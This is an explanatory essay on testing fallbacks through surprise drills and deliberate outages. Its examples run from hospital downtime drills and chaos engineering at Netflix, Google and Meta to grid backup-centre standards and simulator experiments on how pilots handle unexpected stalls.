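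### Unannounced downtime drills in American hospitals

The US government already advises hospitals to run surprise drills for computer failures. Its health technology office, ONC, publishes the SAFER guides, checklists that hospitals use to assess the safety of their electronic health records. One of the guides, *Contingency Planning* (2025), recommends that hospitals train and test staff on procedures for downtime, the periods when the record is unavailable. Its advice on how to do this includes unannounced "downtime drills" at least once a year.

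The previous edition, ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2016), used the same wording for the drill and gave the same frequency, but listed it among examples of potentially useful practices. The 2025 edition puts it under implementation guidance, a slightly firmer heading. ONC marks training and testing staff as "required", its label for practices that a federal rule or condition demands, but does not apply that label to the unannounced drill. It also warns that the guides are not meant for legal compliance and that some guidance may not suit every organisation. A hospital that holds only announced drills is therefore not following ONC's advice, but the guide alone does not put it in breach of a rule.

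In 2016, ONC explained the need for training by singling out organisations that had gone more than a year without a significant outage, because their staff might not know how to work on paper. In 2025 it wrote that many organisations are likely to have such employees at any given time. The newer explanation is probably closer to the truth, since new staff arrive all the time and weren't there for earlier outages.

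The evidence for making drills unannounced looks thin. The 2016 edition cites one source for the drill, a 2013 article by Genes, Chary and Chason on how a single academic medical centre responded to a widespread computer failure. One hospital's experience may be a good reason to hold drills, but it cannot show that unannounced drills work better than announced ones. ONC says the guides are based on the best available evidence and expert consensus, and this item is probably based mostly on consensus.

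*Patient Safety Tool*, an article in the surgery-centre trade publication Becker's ASC, describes four centres run by BayCare Health System in Florida that hold an unannounced downtime drill every year. Staff record each drill on a one-page form with yes-or-no questions and space for an action plan. They use the same form after real outages, which lets managers compare the two.

A yearly surprise drill, though, reaches only the staff on duty at that hour, and in a hospital that runs day and night, most will be off duty. A nurse could work there for several years without taking part. The drill can show how one shift coped, but it can't replace training for everyone else.

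### Leaked dates

Drills become harder to keep secret as they involve more people. Evacuation experts told Gwynne and colleagues that secrecy is hard to maintain, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that an attack exercise would be hard to plan confidentially because site staff and outside responders may have to approve the plan beforehand.

Small drills are easier to keep secret. An outside body ran the New York drills, which needed an actor, an evaluator and at most two insiders. The insiders could still have tipped off a colleague, and a manager who knew the date could have added a nurse to the shift. Foote and colleagues did not report checking whether either happened. An organiser could ask participants during the debriefing when they first suspected a drill, and compare the shift's roster with those of the surrounding weeks. If half the ward knew, the result still has some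 value as the score of an announced drill, as long as the organiser reports it as one.

Managers also have less reason to leak a drill's date when failure has few consequences for them. Hospitals used the New York results in their improvement plans. If a regulator had attached fines to those results, the two insiders would have been more tempted to leak the date. No-notice drills may therefore work best when little depends on the results, which is a problem for using them as inspections.

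### Surprise that wears off

Staff get used to surprise drills too, and if the computer goes down for an hour every spring, they will begin to expect it. Supporters of these drills usually reply that constant expectation is the aim. A triage nurse who thinks any feverish patient might be an actor will ask everyone about travel, and that habit protects the people in the waiting room whether or not the next patient is real. A ward that might lose its computers on any day has a reason to keep paper forms stocked.

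The reply is more convincing for checks that staff can easily repeat at every encounter than for drills that teach a narrow cue. Staff could learn to look for fever, rash and foreign travel and miss an infection that looks different. The nuclear plants had this problem with exercises on known dates, and an unknown date would not obviously have fixed it. A surprise drill with the same content every year can become as much of a ritual as an announced one. To avoid that, organisers must also change the scenario, which makes results harder to compare from year to year.

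### What a failed surprise drill shows

When people fail a no-notice drill, the cause can also be unclear. If a ward cannot find its paper charts at 3 a.m., its nurses may lack the skill, or there may be too few of them. Foote and colleagues acknowledged that staffing and patient numbers could have affected performance on a given day, and that they had evaluated neither. Long waits for triage can account for very few of the failures in their study, because evaluators recorded a triage time of 30 minutes or less in 93 of the 95 drills. A shortage could still have slowed the later steps, for example if every isolation room was occupied.

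This objection is weaker than it seems for the hospital as a whole. Patients in a real outage will depend on whatever staff are present, so a fallback that works only with a full team has failed them. An announced drill with a hand-picked shift would have hidden the shortage. The ambiguity matters more when managers use the result to judge individual nurses or decide what to fix. A manager who sees only "failed" may order more training for people who already know the procedure and were looking after twice their normal number of patients.

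Organisers can reduce the ambiguity by recording how many staff were on duty, how many patients they had and which supplies were missing when the drill began. They can then repeat the drill on an announced date with the same team and normal staffing. If the team passes, the hospital probably needs more nurses at night rather than another training session.

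## The case for switching off the real system

Keeping a drill's date secret does not change which systems stay on during it. When a hospital ward practises on paper while the electronic record is still running, other equipment that needs the same servers keeps working. The label printer or the drug-dispensing cabinet might need them, and the ward would find that out only in a real outage.

Supporters of live withdrawal therefore switch off the working system, within limits, and watch what else stops. The programmer jyn gives a small example of a hidden dependency in *brownouts reveal system boundaries*, a blog post written the day after a worldwide outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. During the outage, jyn's consulting firm lost its time-tracking tool and only then learned that the tool relied on Cloudflare.

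Most experience with switching off real systems in drills comes from companies that run large online services. Their engineers change the software constantly and no one knows every connection in it, so they have a strong reason to look for dependencies by experiment.

### Chaos engineering at Netflix

Netflix runs a program called Chaos Monkey, which randomly shuts down some of the company's virtual servers while they are serving customers. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, explain that the program runs only in working hours, when engineers can respond quickly if a service fails. They report that everyone at Netflix now routinely designs services to survive the loss of a server. This is the company's own account and gives no outage figures from before and after, but engineers who might lose a server on any weekday have a clear incentive to plan for it.

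Netflix developed this practice into what it calls chaos engineering, which means experimenting on a live system to build confidence that it can withstand disruption. The Netflix team also posted a short statement of the method online, *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, last updated in March 2019. The procedure below combines the statement's four basic steps with the safeguards that Basiri and colleagues describe. The example is their hypothetical experiment on the bookmark service, which records where a viewer stopped watching.

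1. **Define normal service by a number.** Netflix counts how many users start a video each second. The count follows a regular daily pattern, so engineers notice when it departs from it, and it measures something customers care about.
2. **Predict that the number will hold.** If the bookmark service fails, the player can start the video from the beginning, so people should start videos at the usual rate.
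3. **Limit who is exposed.** The engineers choose a small percentage of users and divide them into two groups.
4. **Remove the component for one group.** Every request to the bookmark service from those users fails, while the other group keeps the normal service.
5. **Compare the groups, and stop if things go wrong.** Netflix may end an experiment early because of internal signs, such as slow responses, before viewers notice anything. Fixing the stopping point beforehand saves an argument during the failure.
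6. **Repair what broke and repeat.** Netflix changes its software hundreds of times a day, so an old result gradually becomes weaker evidence.

Before the test, a Netflix engineer names a number that should hold steady, and this prediction can turn out to be wrong. Making a prediction separates this method from breaking things to see what happens. It also separates it from the ritual that critics of announced drills describe, in which people can decide afterwards that the result was good enough.

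*Principles of Chaos Engineering* also gives engineers a duty to contain the harm to customers, under the heading "Minimize Blast Radius". This protects people but weakens the test. Suppose a service normally gets its data from a cache, a fast temporary store, and falls back to the main database if the cache fails. Basiri and colleagues use a similar case and note that the fallback puts more load on whatever sits behind the cache. An experiment that cuts off the cache for 1% of users will add little load to the database, so it would give no warning that the database may collapse if everyone loses the cache at once.

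Netflix partly deals with this through a larger monthly exercise, Chaos Kong, which rehearses the loss of a whole geographical region. The company rents its servers from Amazon and cannot switch off an Amazon region, so it simulates the loss by redirecting customers to other regions. Those regions carry real extra load, but the region that is supposed to have failed is still there.

Netflix's engineers prefer live experiments even when they could test on a full copy of the system, because simulated customers never behave exactly like real ones. Other practitioners may be more cautious. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of what practitioners and researchers have written about the method, found many sources on defining normal service and forming a prediction, but fewer on experimenting on the live system. Companies may mostly experiment on copies, or people may just write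 less about live experiments, which are riskier.

### Google's earthquake

Google's exercises put more strain on people. Its engineers founded the Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Krishnan (2012), who ran it for several years, describes it in *Weathering the Unexpected*. Once a year, over several days, Google deliberately breaks live systems and bars key staff, experts and managers from helping to fix them.

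The programme's teams first wrote tests that caused no disruption, and some were not very useful. Later Google took down the servers that hold its source code and found that several critical functions had no copy elsewhere. It then simulated an earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area by switching off a data centre there.

Some teams tried to work around the loss by moving their services to their own desktop computers. This failed because the organisers had also disconnected the headquarters campus in Mountain View, where those computers were. The data centre's loss then broke the login systems in ways that few people had foreseen, and most teams could not get into their computers. The engineers all went to dinner at the same time and overwhelmed the cafés.

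Several of the most instructive failures involved people and procedures:

| What Google relied on | What happened |
|---|---|
| An emergency communications plan with a telephone conference line | In the first exercise, exactly one person found the plan and joined the right call |
| Offices elsewhere taking over urgent alerts | Redirecting the alerts required a system that the "earthquake" had taken down |
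| A system for approving internal business decisions, which moved successfully to another site | All the critical approvers were in Mountain View and out of reach, and only they could change the list of approvers |
| An emergency spending procedure, needed to buy diesel for generators in a simulated power cut | Staff did not know where to find it, and one employee offered to put a six-figure bill on his own credit card |

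Google had written most of these plans down, and a review of the documents would probably have passed them. The telephone line also shows why one exercise is not enough. In the next drill more than 100 people found the plan, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40 callers, which nobody could have discovered while only one person was calling. On another call, someone put the line on hold and everyone had to listen to the music.

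Krishnan told Claburn (2013), in *Google Vs. Zombies*, that an early exercise about zombies invading a data centre was "more of a people problem" because zombies go after the staff. The joke scenario let the organisers remove people as well as machines. An automatic backup that works perfectly may still be useless if the only person allowed to authorise it is unavailable.

The exercises are expensive. Hundreds of engineers and operations staff take part, and Krishnan acknowledges that DiRT has caused accidental outages and sometimes cost Google revenue. Experts from different teams review every test, each test needs a plan for undoing it, and a command centre monitors all the tests under way. If a service's owners already know it would fail, the organisers exempt it from the test and record a failure, because they would learn nothing new from an outage. No service can pass without being tested.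 This rule would suit any fallback drill. For example, a ward that knows it has no paper forms should record a failure and order some before anyone switches off its computers.

DiRT is still not fully realistic. Krishnan counts it as an advantage that all the right people are available at a moment's notice if a test goes wrong. Google bars its experts from the response but keeps them on call, and it could not keep them on call in a real earthquake. The account also comes from the programme's own manager, and it describes problems found and fixed but includes no measure of whether Google now has fewer or shorter outages.

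### Taking down a service because it was too reliable

Google also switches off one of its systems, Chubby, for a different reason. Chubby is a lock service, which programs on many machines use to agree which of them is in charge of something. Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, reports that it also stores small amounts of data reliably and that single installations were already handling tens of thousands of client programs.

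The worldwide version of Chubby failed so rarely that engineers on other teams built services that could not run without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways Google's customers noticed. Chubby's reliability had created this danger because it left nobody with experience of working without it.

Google measures a service's reliability against a target. A service with a target of 99.99% availability may be down for about 13 minutes in a 90-day quarter. Chubby's engineers aim to meet its target without greatly exceeding it. If real failures in a quarter have not already brought availability below the target, they take Chubby down on purpose. Any team that has recently come to depend on Chubby discovers this within months, at a time when engineers are ready for the outage.

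Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in the company's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, turns this into general advice, "Don't overachieve", because users rely on the performance they get, whatever the provider has promised. To prevent over-reliance, a provider can plan outages, refuse some requests, or design a system so that it does not run faster when few people are using it.

Chaos engineering tests whether a service can survive a loss, while the Chubby outages are meant to change how people build their services. They are the clearest precedent for withdrawing a tool, including an AI tool, so that its users do not depend on it. The reasoning also fits the American health technology office's concern about hospitals whose computers rarely fail.

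The comparison with people is limited because Chubby's users were engineers at the same company who could rewrite their programs once an outage had exposed the mistake, and a repaired program stays repaired until someone changes it. A nurse's ability to keep paper charts, however, fades without practice, and one outage a quarter might be enough to maintain it or far too little. The Chubby case doesn't show which, because Google based the interval on an availability target, not on how quickly people forget. Google's chapter also gives no count of the dependencies that the outages exposed.

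jyn would go much further and require every internet service provider to be down for at least 24 hours a year, or about 0.3% of the time. Otherwise, jyn argues, hospitals and water treatment plants will end up depending on the internet without a backup. The proposal would impose the same harm on customers who have prepared and customers who have not. jyn also notes why companies do not do this voluntarily, which is that planned outages of public services would drive customers away.

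An organisation can get part of the benefit without a law by blocking its own access to a supplier for an hour, at a time of its choosing. This would show what its staff and software do without the supplier, but not reveal dependencies further along the chain. For example, if jyn's firm had blocked its own connection to Cloudflare, the company that runs the time tracker might still have reached Cloudflare.

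### What Facebook had never switched off

Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down for about six hours on 4 October 2021, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by an engineer at Meta (formerly Facebook). The outage is a useful test of live withdrawal because the company had for years been running "storms", large exercises in which it takes a service, a data centre or an entire region offline.

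Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a command run during routine maintenance had disconnected all its data centres. The command was meant to check the capacity of the backbone, the private network between the data centres, and a bug kept a tool from blocking it. Facebook had also set up its smaller sites, which tell the rest of the internet where to find its servers, to stop doing so if they lost contact with the data centres. They all lost contact, so nobody outside could find servers that were still running.

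The failure also made repair harder, because engineers could not reach the data centres through the normal network or the separate emergency network, and many of the tools they would have used to investigate had stopped working. Facebook sent people to the buildings, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. According to DatacenterDynamics, employees were also locked out of their offices.

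Facebook had never run a storm drill in which the whole backbone went down. When it drilled the loss of one region, engineers elsewhere presumably still had a working network and their usual tools. Limiting the drills to one region kept them safe, but it also preserved what the engineers would need most in a larger failure. The cache example above has the same weakness, and so does a drill in which one ward goes on paper while the pharmacy can still look up every patient.

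The storms did help with the recovery. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have damaged electrical equipment or caused new crashes. Facebook credits the drills with teaching its engineers how to bring the load back gradually, and it had no further system-wide failures that day. Years earlier, Jay Parikh, then one of its engineering executives, had told AIwire (2016) that taking a region down was quick, but restoring it to normal was much harder and needed heavy investment.

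Finding a weakness also need not lead to removing it. After the outage, Facebook concluded that strong protection against intruders was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That choice is defensible, and the company could make it knowingly only because it had seen how long the recovery took.

Meta has since made its exercises harder. In the "Power Storms" described by @Scale (2023), the site of an engineering conference, Meta stops a whole region, powers down its servers in an orderly way and then restores them. The orderly shutdown works like advance notice, because it gives the software time to save its work and hand over its tasks. Meta (2026) reports a harder version in which engineers cut the power to a region without any protective action beforehand. After a delay chosen to match the usual response time in real incidents, they isolate the region from the rest of the network.

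Meta worked up to cutting the power to large live regions. It began with new regions not yet in service and copies of live ones, then moved on to its newest and smallest live regions. It decided beforehand to accept brief errors and some broken equipment, but not lost data, permanent damage to a building or lasting effects outside the region.

It describes two faults of a kind that smaller tests typically miss. Some of the programs that start all the others needed those others to be running first. The signal telling programs to shut down also reached the programs sending it, so some services never received it. Meta had tested power loss thoroughly on single sections of a data centre, but a region is usually 50 to 60 times larger and has to restart from nothing. The exercises so far have mostly covered storage and databases, and Meta is still working towards testing regions that are serving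 live users.

### When people are the backup

In most of these exercises, one automated system takes over from another. A second region takes over the traffic, or a default setting replaces a missing one, while engineers supervise. Google's exercise with missing approvers is partly an exception, but nobody there had to spend hours doing the computers' normal work by hand. Several features that make switching off live systems tolerable at Netflix are missing when the fallback is a person.

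One is the ability to undo the test. Netflix can end the bookmark experiment by letting the requests through again, and viewers have lost almost nothing. But if a ward has worked on paper for four hours, switching the electronic record back on leaves it with two sets of notes. The electronic record is out of date until staff have copied in every dose and test result, and a doctor who relies on it could order a drug that a patient has already had. Stopping a drill in a hurry may therefore be one of the more dangerous parts of it, and a plan for doing so has to cover who will copy the notes and how staff will know which record to trust in the meantime.

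A short live drill shows whether staff can start the fallback, but it gives little evidence about how long they can keep it going. People tire in a way that machines do not. A backup server that handles the load for an hour will often handle it for ten, unless a queue or a disk fills up. A ward may do well for the first hour, when everyone is alert and the manager is watching, and then struggle when lunch breaks are due and the day's test results arrive.

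Netflix has millions of subscribers, so even a small percentage of them is a large group, but a hospital drill covers far fewer cases. If a hospital makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 100 drug orders and working on paper doubles this to 2, it would need about 2,300 orders in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than one ward produces in an afternoon. The hospital would have to measure something more frequent, such as the time from a doctor's order to the first dose, and accept that an uneventful drill is weak evidence of safety.

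A live drill in a hospital can hurt patients, whereas a viewer who loses a bookmark is only mildly annoyed. The argument for using the real system is strongest where faults are likely to be hidden and their effects are easy to reverse. Many manual fallbacks are likely to have hidden faults, but the effects are not easy to reverse. Organisers can still follow Meta's sequence, starting with the training copy of the system, then a quiet clinic, then a single ward with extra nurses standing by.

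### Two hours a year on the power grid

The North American electricity grid is a useful comparison because a regulator requires its operators to test a fallback that people run. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards, and the US energy regulator, FERC, can enforce them. The standard on losing a control centre applies to the organisations that coordinate the grid, balance supply with demand and operate transmission lines. A 2025 FERC filing listed the second version of this standard as the approved one.

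NERC's *EOP-008-2* requires each grid operator to have a plan for moving to backup facilities, which must be fully working within two hours of losing the primary control center. The plan must cover data links, voice communications, power supply, security, the tools that show operators the state of the grid, and who has the authority to decide on the move. Operators must test the plan once a year, measure how long the change takes and run the backup for at least two continuous hours. The previous version, *EOP-008-1*, had the same yearly test and two-hour minimum run.

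The standard also forbids the main and backup facilities from depending on each other for the functions it requires. Live withdrawal is good at finding this kind of fault, and Facebook lost its normal and emergency networks together. A written rule against shared dependencies helps only if someone looks for them.

The yearly test is compulsory, unlike the downtime drills recommended to American hospitals, but it is milder than the drills Google runs on its own systems. The standard requires only a "simulated loss" of the main control centre, so a company can apparently comply while the main centre keeps running and its staff stand ready to take back control. The date need not be secret. This caution is understandable, since a mistake could cut off electricity to people who never agreed to a drill.

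Operators in this test mostly move to a backup centre that has its own displays, data and telephones. The exercise therefore tests whether they can move and carry on with similar tools, but not whether they could balance the grid without them.

Two hours is also short. The Facebook outage lasted about three times as long, and a control centre lost to a fire could be out of use for months. A two-hour test can end before anyone is tired or one shift has to brief the next. If a company has five crews and tests a different one each year, each crew gets one such test in five years, apart from its other training. Two hours is only the minimum, so a company that wanted to learn more could run the backup through the night and across a change of shift.

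## How much worse people perform when a failure is unexpected

Grid operators can meet their yearly requirement with a test that everyone on shift knows is coming. If crews would do much worse without the warning, the result mostly shows how they perform when they are ready, rather than how they would perform in a real emergency.

Researchers can measure the effect of surprise by giving people the same failure with and without warning. Aviation suits this method because pilots can safely experience a stall in a simulator, but even there the evidence is thin. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) judged in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review funded by the US aviation regulator, that a formal meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate studies) was not possible. Estimates of the effect therefore rest on single experiments with about 20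 pilots each.

### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots on three abnormal events that airlines must cover in regular training. Each pilot faced the events both as they are presented in training and in different circumstances.

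*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 pilots responded correctly to every emergency when it was presented in the familiar form. When it was presented in the unfamiliar form, they frequently struggled or made critical errors. Casner blamed drills in which "people know exactly what's coming and when".

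The perfect scores matter as much as the errors, because an airline that tested these pilots only in the familiar way would have found no weakness in them, however often it repeated the test. The crew of flight 447 had a similar record with the airspeed procedure.

The press release gives no count of the errors, so it is better evidence that performance fell than of how far it fell. The researchers also removed the pilots' warning and made the emergency look different from the one they had practised. Some of the errors might have occurred even with notice, because an unfamiliar version of a failure may be hard to recognise. Landman and colleagues add that the 2013 study did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised.

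Schroeder and colleagues (2014) gave pilots surprise stalls while evaluating simulator models for airline training. The pilots had substantial difficulty applying the recovery procedure they had learned. The study had no comparison run in which pilots expected the stall, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes came from surprise.

### The same stall with and without warning

Landman and colleagues designed their 2017 experiment to fill that gap. Twenty male airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, each faced the same stall twice in a moving simulator, once expecting it and once not. Half of them had the expected stall first.

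Pilots who come to a simulator to practise stalls will expect a stall, so the researchers used a cover story. They said the pilots would first recover from stalls and other unusual positions to help validate the simulator, and then judge how realistic some simulated illusions were. The first part was really a refresher, with a briefing on the recovery procedure and eight practice recoveries. The second part was invented, and to make it believable the researchers gave the pilots a questionnaire about their experience of spatial disorientation, a false sense of how the aircraft is moving or which way is up.

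The two test runs followed this practice. In the warned run, the pilots knew that something outside their control would stall the aircraft when they crossed a landmark about three minutes in. In the unwarned run, the experimenters asked them to start a climb at the landmark and to notice any odd sensation of pitching. Just before they reached it, the experimenters asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale mounted low beside the throttle levers. While they looked away from the flight displays, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds and, without the pilots' knowledge, the simulator adjusted the controls to raise the nose.

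The deception worked. All 20 pilots reported afterwards that they had not expected an upset at the landmark in the unwarned run.

The researchers scored each recovery on four criteria from the US regulator's stall procedure, using the simulator's data rather than an examiner's judgment.

| What the pilot had to do | Met it with warning | Met it without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic thrust at least two seconds before moving the controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
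| Begin by pushing the nose down, without strong roll or rudder inputs at the same time | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down promptly and long enough to keep the stall warning from returning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim, which eases the force needed on the controls, to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer criteria without warning than with it, six met the same number, and none met more. The average time before the first control input rose from 2.02 to 4.12 seconds. One pilot said he had felt "completely unprepared".

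Across all pilots and criteria, there were 80 chances to follow the procedure in each condition. The pilots missed 60 when the stall was a surprise and 34 when they had been warned. Researchers who tested only the surprise stall would have attributed all 60 misses to surprise.

A pilot could lower the nose and still fail the criterion, so the fall from 16 to 6 does not mean that ten pilots forgot to lower it. One pilot met all four criteria when he expected the stall. When the stall came without warning, he pushed the controls fully forward, but he failed the criterion because one wing had started to drop and he corrected the roll at the same moment. His mistake was much less serious than the flight 447 pilot's, who kept pulling the nose up.

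### How much weight the stall experiment can bear

With only 20 pilots, the percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 52% for 6 out of 20, and about 58% to 92% for 16 out of 20. These ranges do not overlap, so warning almost certainly helped these pilots begin the recovery correctly, but how much it helped is far less certain. The evidence on the other three criteria is weaker, and the result for the third is only just statistically significant.

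The distraction is a bigger problem. The pilots were looking down at a sickness scale when the stall began, so part of the two-second delay may be the time they took to look up. Landman and colleagues say the distraction probably affected measures such as response time, but they treat the four criteria as evidence about surprise. The delay may have affected those criteria too. In the simulator, one wing dropped if the pilot did not stop the stall quickly. A pilot who reacted two seconds later might have faced a steeper bank and had more reason to correct it strongly, which would fail the second criterion.

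The distraction is defensible if the aim is to predict performance in real failures, since pilots in the study called it very realistic and people at work are often looking at something else when equipment fails. It is a bigger problem for the claim that a mismatch in the pilot's mind caused the errors, because the design cannot separate the effect of that mismatch from the effect of looking in the wrong place.

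The pilots had also not mastered the procedure. Even with warning, about half of them failed each of three criteria, and the researchers could not rule out that full training would make pilots resistant to surprise. The 747 study makes this less likely, because its pilots handled the familiar form of the emergency faultlessly and still struggled with the unfamiliar one. But the emergency itself had changed, so neither study gave fully proficient pilots an identical failure with and without notice.

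All 20 pilots recovered the aircraft in both runs, and none came near a critical safety limit. They lost an average of 1,693 feet of height without warning and 1,508 feet with it. Once they had started to act, the recovery took about as long in both runs. Pass-or-fail grading on recovery alone would therefore have shown no difference between the runs. The extra 185 feet or so is harmless at cruising height but might not be just after take-off.

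Scores from tests where pilots expect the failure are still useful, because no pilot in this study did better when the failure was a surprise. If that holds more widely, an organisation learns more from a failed announced drill than from a passed one. People who cannot carry out the fallback when they expect the failure are unlikely to manage it when surprised, but those who pass an announced drill may still fail a surprise one.

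### Surprise, startle or something else

Landman and colleagues checked that the unwarned run had surprised the pilots as intended. On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots' average rating of their surprise rose from 1.4 with warning to 8.4 without, and their rating of startle rose from 1.2 to 4.3. Heart rate climbed by about 14 beats a minute in both runs, and ratings of anxiety did not clearly differ. The unwarned run was therefore mainly surprising but also somewhat startling.

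Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate startle from surprise in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. They had 26 professional pilots each fly eight short flights alone in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft. Six flights included an event, such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or a main display going black, and the other two were normal.

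Around each event, the pilots heard numbers through a headset. They had to click a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one, but they knew that flying the aircraft came first. The researchers compared how quickly each pilot clicked with how quickly the same pilot clicked on the runway. After every flight, the pilots answered questions that gave a startle score and a surprise score, each from 1 to 5.

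Pilots took 49 milliseconds longer to answer for each extra point of startle they reported, after adjusting for differences between pilots and between flights. Each extra point of surprise went with a delay of 2 milliseconds, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither startle nor surprise had a clear effect on how many answers were correct.

This weakens the claim that surprise itself harms performance, but does not refute it. Chen and colleagues compared pilots who met the same event and reported different amounts of surprise. They did not give any pilot the same failure with and without warning. In the six flights with an event, the average surprise score was between 3.4 and 4.3 out of 5, so most pilots were fairly surprised and there was limited variation to analyse. Across all eight flights, answers were slower in the more surprising ones. Those flights also tended to be more startling,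 and several required the pilot to fight the controls, so the pattern does not show which feature was responsible.

The pilots also had reason to be on guard. The researchers had explained to them before the flight what startle and surprise meant, and odd things kept happening during the two-hour session. Shortly before each event, the pilots got a warning that the number task was about to start. The researchers added extra rounds of the task at quiet moments so that it would not give the events away, but the session still differed from an ordinary working day.

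A pilot who ignores the numbers for a few seconds to control an aircraft with a dead engine is following the instructions, so a slower answer does not necessarily mean worse flying. The engine failure slowed answers by an average of 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds in a normal take-off. The lightning strike slowed them by only 0.12 seconds, although it produced the highest startle scores. The pilots didn't have to do anything about the lightning, so the extra work of handling the engine failure probably slowed their answers more than being startled did.

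Even moving from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would correspond to a difference of about 0.2 seconds, a tenth of the delay in the stall experiment. The comparison is rough, because the tasks were different and Chen and colleagues think that startle in their simulator was probably milder than in a real emergency. But it suggests that startle alone did not cause the surprised pilots' two-second delay.

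Warning clearly made a difference in the stall experiment, but the reason is unclear. The unwarned pilots may have misunderstood the situation, been startled, been looking elsewhere, or missed the chance to prepare their first move. An organiser who only wants to know how people cope without notice doesn't need to settle this, but it matters when choosing a remedy. Practice in diagnosing faults would do little for someone who was looking away, and a louder alarm might make startle worse.

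### What a warning gives people

Part of the difficulty is that a warning gives people several advantages at once:

- **Readiness to act.** People who know that something is about to happen watch the right display, put down other work and have their hands near the controls.
- **Knowledge of what will fail.** They can decide on the first step beforehand and do not have to work out what is wrong.
- **Time to revise.** They can reread the procedure, practise it or ask a colleague who has done it before.

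The warned pilots in the stall experiment knew that the failure would be a stall and roughly where it would happen. Both runs came soon after the same briefing and practice, so a refresher could not explain the difference between them. Most people who meet a real failure have had no such refresher. Landman and colleagues cite Ledegang and Groen (2015), in which pilots had trouble recovering from a stall when they had not just reviewed the procedure. The gap in performance between an announced drill and a real failure could therefore be wider than the experiment suggests.

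The gap could also be narrower, because the experimenters persuaded the pilots that something different was about to happen and drew their eyes away at the critical moment. An employee who is merely not expecting an outage is in a better position than those pilots were.

When a paper-charting drill is announced a week ahead, ward staff are ready for it, can review how to chart on paper, and know what has failed as soon as it begins. A drill held without notice removes most of the readiness and review, but staff still know immediately what has failed.

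### Why the figures do not carry over to other trades

The stall result does not give a general rule for discounting announced drills. On the second criterion, 80% of pilots succeeded with warning and 30% without, so the success rate without warning was 0.375 times the rate with it. If 90% of a hospital's nurses start paper charting correctly in an announced drill, applying that ratio would predict about 34% without notice, but a result from pilots recovering from stalls doesn't establish the ratio for nurses switching to paper.

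The stall result can be applied to the nurses in three ways, which give success rates without notice ranging from about a third to about two-thirds. In the stall result, success fell from 80% to 30%. If the nurses' success rate falls by the same proportion, it drops from 90% to 34%. If it falls by the same 50 percentage points, it drops to 40%. If their failure rate rises by the same factor of 3.5, it goes from 10% to 35%, and 65% succeed. All three calculations use the data correctly, but for a hospital that scored 40% in its announced drill, the second gives a success rate below zero.

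The answer also depends on the criterion. For the same pilots in the same few minutes, the ratio was 0.375 for starting with the nose, 0.55 for switching off the automatic thrust and 0.33 for using the trim.

Even with better arithmetic, the rule would not hold, because the effect depends on how much time people have to respond, and that differs between trades. A pilot in a stall must take the right action within seconds, so a two-second delay uses up much of the time available. A ward that loses its electronic record usually has minutes before the next dose is due. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, report that startle disrupts simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and can impair information processing for 30 to 60 seconds. A nurse could be impaired for that long and still give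 the next dose on time.

A nurse who sees a blank screen with an error message also knows what has failed, whereas the pilots had to identify a stall while they were expecting an illusion. Other hospital failures are harder to spot. If the record keeps running but shows yesterday's drug doses, staff may work from it for hours. The lack of warning could then have a much larger effect than in the cockpit, with staff failing to notice the problem at all.

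Even in aviation, most surprises have few consequences. Researchers who studied the surprises that automation causes in ordinary flying found them common and mostly harmless. Diarra and colleagues found 4,361 reports that mentioned surprise and 583 that mentioned startle in a US database of reported flight incidents, but pilots choose what to report, so the counts don't show how often either occurs. The stall experiment, by contrast, used an urgent event in which hesitation shows up at once.

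The flight simulator experiments also could not measure how much notice helps an organisation prepare. Before an announced drill, a hospital ward can choose who works the shift and restock its forms. Without notice, the lack of these preparations could harm a ward's performance more than any effect on how nurses think.

### An experiment for a hospital ward

A hospital could answer the question for itself by testing teams, not individuals, since nurses would cope with an outage together. Each team can take part only once, because people who have met the surprise will expect it the second time. The hospital would therefore assign teams at random to four groups and give them all the same failure, the loss of the electronic record, with mock patients and a training copy of the software:

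- Group A receives no notice.
- Group B hears five minutes beforehand that something is about to fail.
- Group C hears five minutes beforehand that the electronic record is about to fail.
- Group D hears the same a week beforehand.

Each group has one more advantage than the one before it. Comparing A with B would show how much readiness helps, comparing B with C how much knowing what will fail helps, and comparing C with D how much a week for revision helps. Every team would have the same forms, staffing and patients, so the results would measure the effect on people separately from the effect on rosters and supplies.

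The hard part is keeping group A unsuspecting, because nurses who arrive at a simulated ward will expect something to break. The stall researchers solved this by telling participants a false story. A hospital could avoid lying by asking all staff at the start of the year to agree that training sessions may include undisclosed failures, then running the experiment during sessions on another subject. Group A would have only a vague warning that something might fail, as people in most workplaces do.

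Observers would score video recordings without knowing which group a team belonged to. They would time the first correct dose, count dosing errors and record whether the team followed the paper procedure. Scoring both the procedure and the result would avoid the ambiguity of the stall experiment, in which the pilots' technique got much worse but the outcome hardly changed.

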